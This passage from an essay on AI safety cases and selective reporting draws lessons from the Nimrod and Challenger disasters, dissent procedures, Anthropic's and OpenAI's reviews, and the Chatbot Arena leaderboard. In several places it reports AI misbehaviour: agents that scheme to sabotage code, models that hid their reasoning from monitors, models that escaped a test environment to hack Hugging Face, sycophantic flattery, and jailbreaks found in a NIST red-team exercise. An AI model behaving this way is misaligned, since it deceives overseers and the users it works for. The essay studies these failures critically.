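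Putting numbers on the whole argument is no easier. They give the three parts of the seven-day claim illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to about 43% if the parts are independent and every side-claim is certain. A more cautious method doesn't assume independence and adds up the doubts of 40%, 10% and 20%, so the confidence could be as low as 30%. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves put little weight on the absolute values and use them mainly to compare versions of an argument. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 safety practitioners had a positive view of numerical methods, and 13 had a negative one.

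### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

Barrett and colleagues expect developers to be biased when they write safety cases, because developers are trying to reach a particular answer, which the paper calls motivated reasoning. One result is confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports what they already believe and interpret doubtful evidence as supporting it too. A developer who believes that its model can't hack might choose test tasks that are unlikely to bring out the skill, without intending to mislead anyone.

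To counter this, they propose a checklist. One item is whether the developer has looked for evidence against the claim, and for other interpretations of the evidence in its favour. In their example, the team notices that a test task is difficult and replaces it with an easier one, because a model's failure on an easy task is stronger evidence that it lacks the skill. Other items cover faults in the reasoning, such as designing an exercise on the assumption that models lack the skill it is meant to measure, or using "uplift" (the help a model gives an attacker) in a stricter sense in the top claim than in the claims beneath it.

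Barrett and colleagues also want people whose job is to attack the argument. The team that writes the safety case would first look for weaknesses in it, including through a "pre-mortem" in which everyone assumes that the safety case has failed and tries to explain why. Experts elsewhere in the company, and then outsiders, would look for more defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument. After each round, the team would revise the safety case and record the problems it could not answer. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution are supposed to cancel out. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch by accident. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

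The comparison with a trial makes the safety case look more reliable than it is. Police and prosecutors usually gather much of the evidence for a criminal trial themselves, whereas an AI developer runs most of the tests on its own model and keeps the logs. The challengers may therefore have to argue from evidence that their opponents chose. An internal challenger also works for the same managers as the people who wrote the safety case, and those managers can overrule a sound objection, as happened before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

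A company that finds many defeaters has to decide which to deal with first. Barrett and colleagues suggest considering how much each could reduce confidence in the safety case or damage its logic, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve. This is sensible if the company eventually resolves them all, but a company with a release date could use the same ranking to put off those that need the most work.

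They adapted the Delphi method to estimate how likely each defeater was to hold up. In this method, experts make forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers and forecast again. Their panel was 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, which played roles such as economist and futurist and made up to five rounds of forecasts. They applied the method to eight defeaters from an existing template for a cyberattack safety case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 66% for the doubt that evaluators under pressure may bias the choice of tasks. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning.

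Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour. But fifty copies of one model will tend to miss the same things, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but those questions had clear yes-or-no answers, unlike most doubts about a safety case. The estimates may help a team decide what to look at first, but they are weak evidence about any particular company.

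### A table of open doubts

In a more recent experiment, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published a safety case along with the doubts they had not resolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5, to write some of its product code. The danger they considered is scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims and sabotages the code.

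RobotCorp's safety case includes a table of 18 defeaters. Each has a category, the part of the argument it attacks, a status and a severity. These four give an idea of the contents:

| Part of the argument | Doubt | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under oversight needs the stealth of a top human expert to cause harm | It might act faster than people can respond, however visible it is | Acknowledged, unresolved | High |
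| An agent needs "basic situational awareness" to cause harm | The term is vague enough for evaluators to design or interpret tests towards the answer they want | Open | Moderate |
| The test results on stealth are reliable | The human scores used for comparison are noisy, and the comparison reverses on two of the five tasks | Open, acknowledged | Moderate |
| Oversight works as well on AI as on people | Nobody had evidence for this, and AI differs in speed and in how much it produces | Superseded | Low |

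("Situational awareness" here means a model's understanding of its own circumstances, including how people oversee it.)

Only one of the 18 defeaters is closed. The authors closed it by withdrawing the assumption it attacked and putting stricter controls in its place. They kept the withdrawn assumption in the document, marked as replaced, so that later readers could see the change. Eleven of the 18 concern an inability argument that RobotCorp took from Google DeepMind's own safety case, which had already been through an outside review. The authors now think they should drop that argument. They also changed the decision facing RobotCorp's managers from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls and the safety case.

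This makes it much harder to leave something out unnoticed. If the third row had been left out of the published table, someone who had seen an earlier version could have asked why. The status column also stops a writer from describing a doubt in detail and letting readers assume it was resolved. But RobotCorp is fictional, so nobody lost money by listing its problems, and a real company might list fewer.

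Barrett and colleagues also list questions about "pathological coherence", their term for a safety case that fits together too well. These include "Are awkward facts being excluded?" and whether the case's authors have represented dissenting experts or smoothed their views away. The entry for RobotCorp is "None identified". That may well be true, but a team that had deliberately excluded an awkward fact could write the same thing.

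The decision-maker would also have to write a statement showing that they understand the safety case. In it, they would explain the argument in their own words, predict how it would change if some evidence weakened, and list the parts they do not understand. If something made them uneasy, they would investigate it, and any unease that remained would become a defeater. The RobotCorp trial produced examples of such statements and of tests for them, but nobody has yet used the tests to check whether a decision-maker understands a safety case.

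### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, examined it at length in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The ministry's Nimrod team signed off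 the work, as did QinetiQ, which had not read BAE Systems' reports.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He also wrote that many people assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. They therefore had little reason to search for a hazard, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

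BAE Systems' reports showed the unfinished hazards, and a careful reader could have counted them. The company had recorded its doubts, as the methods in this section require, but presented the work as though they did not matter, and the people who were supposed to check it did not look. Under Assurance 2.0, the open hazards would have left the top claim unsupported, but that would have helped only if someone had applied the rules. A one-page table with a status column might have done more, since a customer could have read it during a meeting. Requiring QinetiQ's representative to explain the argument in their own words might also have helped, because they could hardly have done so without reading it.

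### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted them to try to show that the system is unsafe, as engineers have traditionally done when analysing hazards. On this view, the Nimrod team's assumption was a predictable result of being asked to show that the aircraft was safe.

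Defenders of safety cases have mostly accepted that the bias exists and tried to correct for it. Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters a separate stage, and the trial-like process in Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper assigns that search to people who did not write the argument. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases despite his findings. He recommended making them shorter so that people would use them, and renaming them "risk cases" to turn attention towards what could go wrong.

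These replies answer only part of the objection. A challenger usually arrives after the authors have chosen the structure of the argument and most of the tests, and may spend the available time on the claims already made. If the safety case omits a hazard, there is no claim about it to challenge. Leveson's approach is more likely to find such a hazard because it starts with the ways a system could cause harm. The company still has an incentive to omit the findings, however, and may never show anyone even an excellent report by an engineer told to prove that a model is dangerous.

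Clymer and co-authors suggest that reviewers of frontier AI read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence and others considered and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether a risk case written by a separate team would bring out evidence that the safety case missed.

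### Starting the argument too late

Feakins and colleagues think that work on frontier AI uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice. In their view, developers write most of these safety cases after finishing a model, to show that tests found nothing wrong. Engineers in other industries start the safety case when development begins and update it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes during testing is only one part of the argument. They warn that frontier AI could produce what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision.

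A developer that starts writing its safety case after the final tests has to reconstruct months of earlier results, and people may have forgotten, deleted or explained away the alarming ones. If the team kept a list of hazards from the start, it would record an early version's success at hacking before anyone knew whether the result would be inconvenient. The company could still leave it out later, but someone would have to decide to remove the entry.

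Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues used for their cyberattack example. In the template's original form, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Readers cannot attach an undercutting defeater because the step it would attack is not stated. Barrett and colleagues' longer version, which adds a seven-day limit and side-claims, largely fixes this. It also makes the claim look much less secure, since readers can now see how many conditions must hold for it to be true.

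Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical of safety cases in general. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case *is* a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That fairly describes good practice in other industries, but the Nimrod safety case shows that those industries don't always follow it.

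### What a challenger has to know

Someone can record a defeater only if they know of the evidence behind it. Careful readers can often find undercutting defeaters themselves. For example, an outsider who reads that each hacking exercise lasted an hour can object that an hour is too short. But a challenger usually has to see the logs in which the tools crashed to raise an undermining defeater, and has to know about the successful break-in to rebut the claim with it.

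Challengers can ask general questions, such as whether the company ran any exercises that the safety case leaves out. But if the engineer who set aside the tenth run never told the authors about it, the authors may truthfully answer that they know of none. They could then mark the doubt as resolved and raise their confidence in the claim, even though the log of the break-in was on a server that none of them had thought to check.

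## Dissenting analyses and how they are kept or dropped

Sometimes the engineer who knows about the successful hacking run objects. She may argue that the run was realistic, that the model gives attackers serious help, and that the company should not release it. If her managers release the model anyway, her argument is a dissenting analysis, meaning a reasoned assessment by someone involved in the work that disagrees with the company's conclusion. A safety case can include every test result and still leave out this analysis. Readers would then see the tenth run and the company's reasons for discounting it, but not learn that the person who ran it found those reasons unconvincing.

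A disagreement counts as dissent only if the objector has seen the final conclusion and still rejects it. Most disagreements during drafting end when someone changes the text or persuades the objector. A dissenter usually addresses the colleagues who made the decision and need not accuse anyone, whereas a whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing, often to a regulator or someone else outside the normal chain of command. Dissent also differs from a second opinion that the company commissions, because the person giving one is asked to check the work and may agree with it.

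Suppose four security specialists assess the model, and one is outvoted. Her assessment is a dissent even if she accepts the vote as the company's decision and helps with the release, because the vote did not settle whether she was right.

It is less clear what to do with an analysis that the company has replaced with a better one. An engineer might estimate that the model doubles an amateur's chance of breaking into a hospital network, and a colleague might then find that she compared two groups with different levels of experience. If she accepts the correction, there is no dissent, and the safety case can omit her estimate. If she still thinks her comparison is better, the company has two rival analyses, whichever one her managers prefer, and marking hers "superseded" would conceal a disagreement.

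The hardest case is an analyst who changes her answer after someone questions her. She writes "serious help", talks to a manager for an hour and changes it to "limited help". The manager may have shown her that the model had found the password in a text file. Or he may have asked whether she wanted to hold up a release that the company had already announced, which gave her no new information about the model. The final form looks the same either way, so a reviewer needs both answers and a note of what she learned about the model in between.

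### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. Months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, had warned in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center that without a team dedicated to the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight".

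On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would fall below freezing overnight. That evening they put their case to NASA managers by telephone. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F and had damaged more O-rings than any other. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to press into the gap it has to seal. Boisjoly also presented a chart on which he had written that the second ring might not hold if gas ate through the first. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F.

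NASA's managers did not accept this. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Presidential Commission on the accident that the managers asked the company to reassess its data and show that temperature made the problem more serious. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly testified that the general manager, Jerald Mason, told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the company rejoined the call, it recommended launching.

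Lund resembles the analyst who changes her answer after questioning. Mason had asked him to change roles, but that gave him no reason to think the rubber seal was any safer. The engineers below him had not changed their minds, so their view became a dissent.

Thiokol's new written recommendation described the temperature data as "not conclusive", but it included the engineers' point that colder O-rings would be harder and would take longer to seal. The company kept this counter-evidence but dropped the conclusion its engineers had drawn from it, so a reader would have had to work out the danger alone.

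The Presidential Commission found that the people who approved the Challenger launch did not know about the original recommendation against launching or the engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. NASA prepared for launches through four levels of management, and the managers on the call with the engineers were at the third level from the top. One of them, Judson Lovingood, had advised telling the programme manager at the second level, but Stanley Reinartz, who ran the shuttle projects office, confirmed in testimony that he had decided against it.

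In July 1985, NASA formally restricted launches because of O-ring damage. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The top two levels of management also knew about neither the restriction nor the waivers. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem and that it was in the review papers, but the Presidential Commission went through several inches of paper from the readiness reviews and found no mention of it.

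Telling the top managers might not have stopped the launch. The managers on the call heard the engineers' objections and went ahead. They had seen O-rings damaged on flight after flight without disaster and had come to believe there was a comfortable safety margin. The top managers might have reasoned the same way, although they would at least have had to overrule the engineers knowingly.

### Leaving out the flights without damage

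During the call, the participants discussed a plot of joint temperature against the number of damaged O-rings on seven earlier flights. The coldest flight had three damaged rings, but the warmest, at 75°F, had two, and the points formed a rough U. Some participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

The plot covered only flights with damage. Whoever prepared it had left out the others because they seemed to carry no information about temperature. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley redrew it with every flight in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), and Cherry, in *Challenger*, a teaching handout, reprints their introduction with both versions. The 23 earlier flights divide as follows:

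| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 | 16% |

Someone who sees only the flights with damage will find four cold ones and three warm ones, which suggests nothing. With the other sixteen included, every cold flight had damage and most warm flights had none. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

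$$\binom{7}{4} \Big/ \binom{23}{4} = \frac{35}{8855}$$

or about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the evidence, because it uses a dividing line picked after looking at the data. Even so, the engineers had been asked to show that temperature mattered, and this was the best evidence they could have offered.

The flights missing from the plot were the ones without failures, whereas companies that report selectively usually hide bad results. Asking "Have you left out any failures?" would not have exposed the omission, since all the failures were on the plot. The omission weakened the dissenters' case for delaying the launch, so it is unlikely that anyone meant it to mislead. Cherry also suggests that the warmest point may have done much to hide the trend. If that flight had damaged one ring instead of two, the seven points would have looked less like a U, and people might have seen the trend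 without the other sixteen.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then estimated how dangerous the launch had been. They used logistic regression, which relates the probability *p* of damage to the temperature *t* by

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta t$$

The analysts estimated α and β from the data. A negative β means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They then used the probability of damage to estimate the probability that a joint would fail completely. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure at at least 13% at the forecast temperature of 31°F and around 2% at 60°F, so waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the danger.

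The 13% estimate is less certain than the direction of the trend. Nobody had launched a shuttle within 22 degrees of that temperature, so the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape well beyond the data. The statisticians also knew which joint had failed when they chose what to study. But a manager deciding whether to wait a day didn't need to know whether the risk was 5% or 20%.

### Procedures for recording dissent

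Some organisations have since adopted rules that make it harder for a dissent to go unreported to senior managers. NASA, which lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, lets people on its projects respond to a decision by agreeing, disagreeing but supporting it, or disagreeing and raising a formal dissent. If someone raises a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their separate positions, and a higher-level manager decides. Under such a rule, Reinartz could not have kept a Thiokol engineer's formal dissent to himself, but the engineer would still have had to raise it against his employer's wishes.

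In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off its fuel tank, as it had on Columbia's last flight. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, who was responsible for the decision, heard their argument and overruled them. They recorded their objections on the flight's readiness certificate and did not appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove the objectors wrong, since most flights with an unacceptable risk also return safely.

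The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows any employee to file a "differing professional opinion" against an established position. A three-person panel reviews it, with one member chosen from names the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. A separate process lets staff attach an objection to a document before managers sign it. In 2013, Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument and his appeal, but in 2014 it published the file, so anyone can compare his reasoning with the panel's.

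The effectiveness of these procedures is hard to measure. If nobody files a dissent for a year, everyone may have agreed, or people may have believed that filing one would damage their careers. The number of dissents that managers accept is also a weak measure, because an organisation that makes good initial decisions would accept few. The clearest benefit, though modest, is that a later auditor can find out who objected and why.

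### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Among AI developers, Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing criticism from its own staff. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues announced in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a trial run of the misalignment argument that the company expected to have to make for later models. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. Alongside the report, they published one review by METR and another by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader connects its work to a commitment to internal review in the company's safety framework.

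The reviewers had the same information as the report's writers, checked its facts and redid some of the analysis. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, they were "basically writing a critique". They disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues admitted that they did not accept every concern and that more time might have resolved some of the disagreements, but they preferred to publish without resolving them.

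Anthropic (2025) also showed the reviewers the passages it was redacting, which its technical staff could generally read too, and asked whether each redaction was appropriate. A company can't easily hide an objection by redacting it when so many employees can read the original. Anthropic has kept the practice. METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review of the report on Opus 4.6, and in a later risk report Anthropic again planned to ask internal and external reviewers about redactions.

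Still, Anthropic commissioned this second opinion. It is evidence that the company will publish criticism of its arguments from people who accept its conclusion, but nobody outside the company has seen what it would do if the team concluded that the risk was high. The team had also written an assessment of the evidence that Opus 4 fell short of a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic shared that assessment with METR and left it out of the public report, but disclosed that it existed, so readers know to ask for it.

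Publishing only the final review also hides most of the argument that led to it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes in a footnote that an earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed some problems and answered others, and a few of the remaining issues were new. Review should work this way, but without the footnote readers would not have known how much METR and Anthropic had disagreed. Even with it, they can't tell which objections led to changes and which METR dropped.

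METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of anyone breaking its safety policy in connection with sabotage. That answer would be true even if an employee had objected that the report's central argument was wrong but saw no breach of the policy, so a reviewer who wants to find dissent has to ask about it separately.

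### OpenAI's testers and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive plans. OpenAI disclosed in May that some expert testers had thought before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model had done well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company relied on the test and trial results over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

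A feeling that something is off barely counts as a reasoned assessment. Like Thiokol's engineers, though with far less at stake, the testers had noticed a problem but could not produce a measurement to prove it. A company that requires dissenters to bring numbers will tend to miss the faults it has not learned to measure. OpenAI said it would give such impressions more weight and would block releases over behavioural problems even when its tests looked good. The public learned about the testers only because the update had failed. If users had found it only a little irritating, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention them.

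### Staff warnings in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that senior people "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, companies are reporting their staff's opinions selectively. Hubinger, who had co-written the internal review a year earlier, replied that Coxon was correct. His reply does not contradict the review, which covered the models of mid-2025, but someone who had read only the review would have thought Hubinger was less worried.

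In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Her article mixes claims with very different support:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Many employees no longer think the companies can safely release their strongest models | Unnamed sources |
| In tests, advanced models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it | Unnamed sources |
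| Executives may put profit ahead of safety | Unnamed researchers and employees, as a fear |
| OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases | An OpenAI spokesperson |
| Anthropic delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security | An Anthropic spokesperson |

The first three are allegations that outsiders cannot check, though they may be true, and the number of sources makes outright invention unlikely. It is also unclear what proportion of staff "many employees" represents, because the companies employ thousands of people and some of those who spoke to Mills about whether to keep training new models worked elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees are unnamed and that no executive is quoted answering the charge about profits. OpenAI itself has acknowledged a related incident, in which its models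 escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Anonymous warnings protect the people who give them and can alert the public when nothing else does, but they are a poor substitute for a written dissent on file. A written dissent would name the model and the test, explain why the author rejects the company's conclusion, and include the company's answer, so an auditor could look up the test. Readers of the November warnings can't tell whether two sources are worried about the same model, or whether their managers ever saw the objection in writing.

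### Whether companies should publish dissent

The main argument against publishing dissent is that people will stop writing it. An engineer may tell her manager that a test was badly designed, but hesitate to write it down if reporters, competitors and shareholders will read her memo. Managers might also keep likely objectors off the team or settle awkward questions by phone. Publication could therefore make a company's public reports look more honest while its internal records captured less of what staff thought.

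This is a good argument against publishing every memo, but a much weaker one against recording dissent and giving it to decision-makers and an outside auditor, which would have been enough in the Challenger case. A company could also publish a summary without the author's name, though on a small team colleagues will guess who wrote it. Letting the author decide whether to publish protects candour better, as long as her managers don't pressure her to refuse.

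The other objection is that a minority view may well be wrong, and publishing it could alarm people for nothing. Both are true, but a view that is probably wrong can still be informative. Suppose again that a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and that four specialists assess it independently. Each specialist has a 50% chance of objecting if the model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is safe. The company writes "our specialists were satisfied" if at most one objects.

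| What the reader learns | Chance if the model is dangerous | Chance if it is safe | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our specialists were satisfied" | 31.3% | 94.8% | 3.5% |
| None of the four objected | 6.3% | 65.6% | 1.0% |
| Exactly one objected | 25.0% | 29.2% | 8.7% |

When one specialist objects, she is wrong about 91% of the time. Even so, her objection leaves the reader with almost as much reason to worry as before anyone assessed the model. The company's bland sentence hides a more than eightfold difference in risk. Agreement among specialists who share an office is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, just as agreement among tests is weaker evidence when they share a weak prompt.

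A company can convey most of this information without publishing anyone's memo by stating how many people assessed the model and how many disagreed. Falsely claiming that "none of the four specialists objected" is also riskier than falsely claiming that "our specialists were satisfied", because at least one of the four would know it was a lie.

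## Documented gaps in what AI developers report

Anyone can discuss the tenth hacking run because the company that hid it is fictional. With a real developer, outsiders first have to establish from public evidence that a result existed, and only then can they ask why it is missing. The known cases fall into three groups:

- In an omission shown, public evidence establishes that someone had a result, or made a change, and did not report it.
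- In an omission later corrected, the developer or somebody else has since supplied the missing information.
- In a gap of unknown cause, outsiders cannot tell whether the missing information exists, or why nobody published it.

Like the definition of selective reporting, these labels leave motive aside.

### Omissions shown: private scores on Chatbot Arena

The most thoroughly documented omission involves Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity. The omission closely resembles running many tests and publishing the best one, though it has little direct bearing on safety. Visitors to the site type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from the opponents it beats. A model that leads another by 100 points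 should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies were anonymously testing several unreleased versions of a model at once and did not have to publish the scores. They counted these versions using about 5,800 contests collected from January to March 2025, partly by looking at how the anonymous models answered questions about their identity. They found 10 versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Including the site's separate vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 private versions then released one model publicly, which ranked second.

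A company that submits N versions and publishes only the highest score will, on average, publish a score that is too high. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimated score of version k, and the estimates vary at all, then

$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1, \ldots, \hat\beta_N)] > E[\hat\beta_k]$$

This holds even if every version is equally good, because some will get more favorable voters by chance. The gain depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. That would add about 20 points to the published score if the standard deviation were 10 points, and about 100 if it were 50.

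Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, although more versions should produce a larger gain. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to real scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

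Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. This is true, but a company that tests identical copies and publishes only the higher score benefits from that error.

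Arena's operators make a stronger argument when they point out that a published model keeps collecting votes, so the effect of early luck on its score should fade. Any difference that remains between the versions would be real, and the operators think it is good to help companies find their best version. That is true if the public gets the version that won and if pleasing Arena voters is what makes a model better.

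The two sides also disagree about how open the practice was. LMArena says that it published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider may use it, and that it had helped Cohere test nine such models since January 2025. Several of the critical paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, while LMArena was defending its own product. But both sides agree that unpublished scores exist, since LMArena says it has only ever published results for publicly available models. Nobody outside Meta knows how much those scores influenced which model it released, because a company may also choose a version for its cost or its results elsewhere.

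Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Readers would then know that the score might partly reflect luck, but they still wouldn't see the other versions' scores.

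Private testing also gives companies more data, since each version collects prompts from voters. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. LMArena said it would start marking retired models explicitly.

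### Omissions shown: quiet policy changes and an unpublished study

Omissions in safety frameworks are easier to prove than omissions of test results, because anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. The question was whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn that a particular commitment had changed. Some accounts named a commitment, or the group it belonged to, without explaining how it had changed, so Zhu calculated two rates:

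$$\text{strict} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Developers' accounts omitted 30% of material changes entirely (the lenient rate), and the share rises to 64% when changes they mentioned only partly are included (the strict rate). Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to announce 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. They also replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address or version label, so two people could hold different documents with the same name.

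Zhu considers two explanations. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch. When specialists divide up the work, nobody sees every change, so whoever writes the changelog will miss some. That explains unannounced changes but not why so many of them weaken a commitment. The second explanation is that organisations tend to display rules that differ from what they do, which would make unfavourable changes less visible. A more ordinary possibility is that an editor can drop an old promise unintentionally while shortening a paragraph, whereas someone has to draft a new one deliberately.

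Anyone can confirm the unannounced changes in the published texts, but the percentages are less certain. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, although Anthropic was among the developers studied. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 codes, and repeated runs of the model mostly produced the same codes, but no second person coded the changes independently.

Anthropic also provides the best example of avoiding the problem. It has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the comparison showed all five material changes. A reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed one and learned only part of another.

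Public bodies withhold results too. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. NIST did not publish the completed report on the exercise.

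Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the reason for the omission, though not the omission itself, rests on unnamed sources. The Decoder notes that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan called for the same kind of testing.

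### Omissions later corrected

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, quickly rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were confused because they thought it was worse than several models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, repeats a likely explanation from TechCrunch, that Meta had entered a version slightly different from the public one, "optimized for conversationality". Chatbot Arena's operators then added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower.

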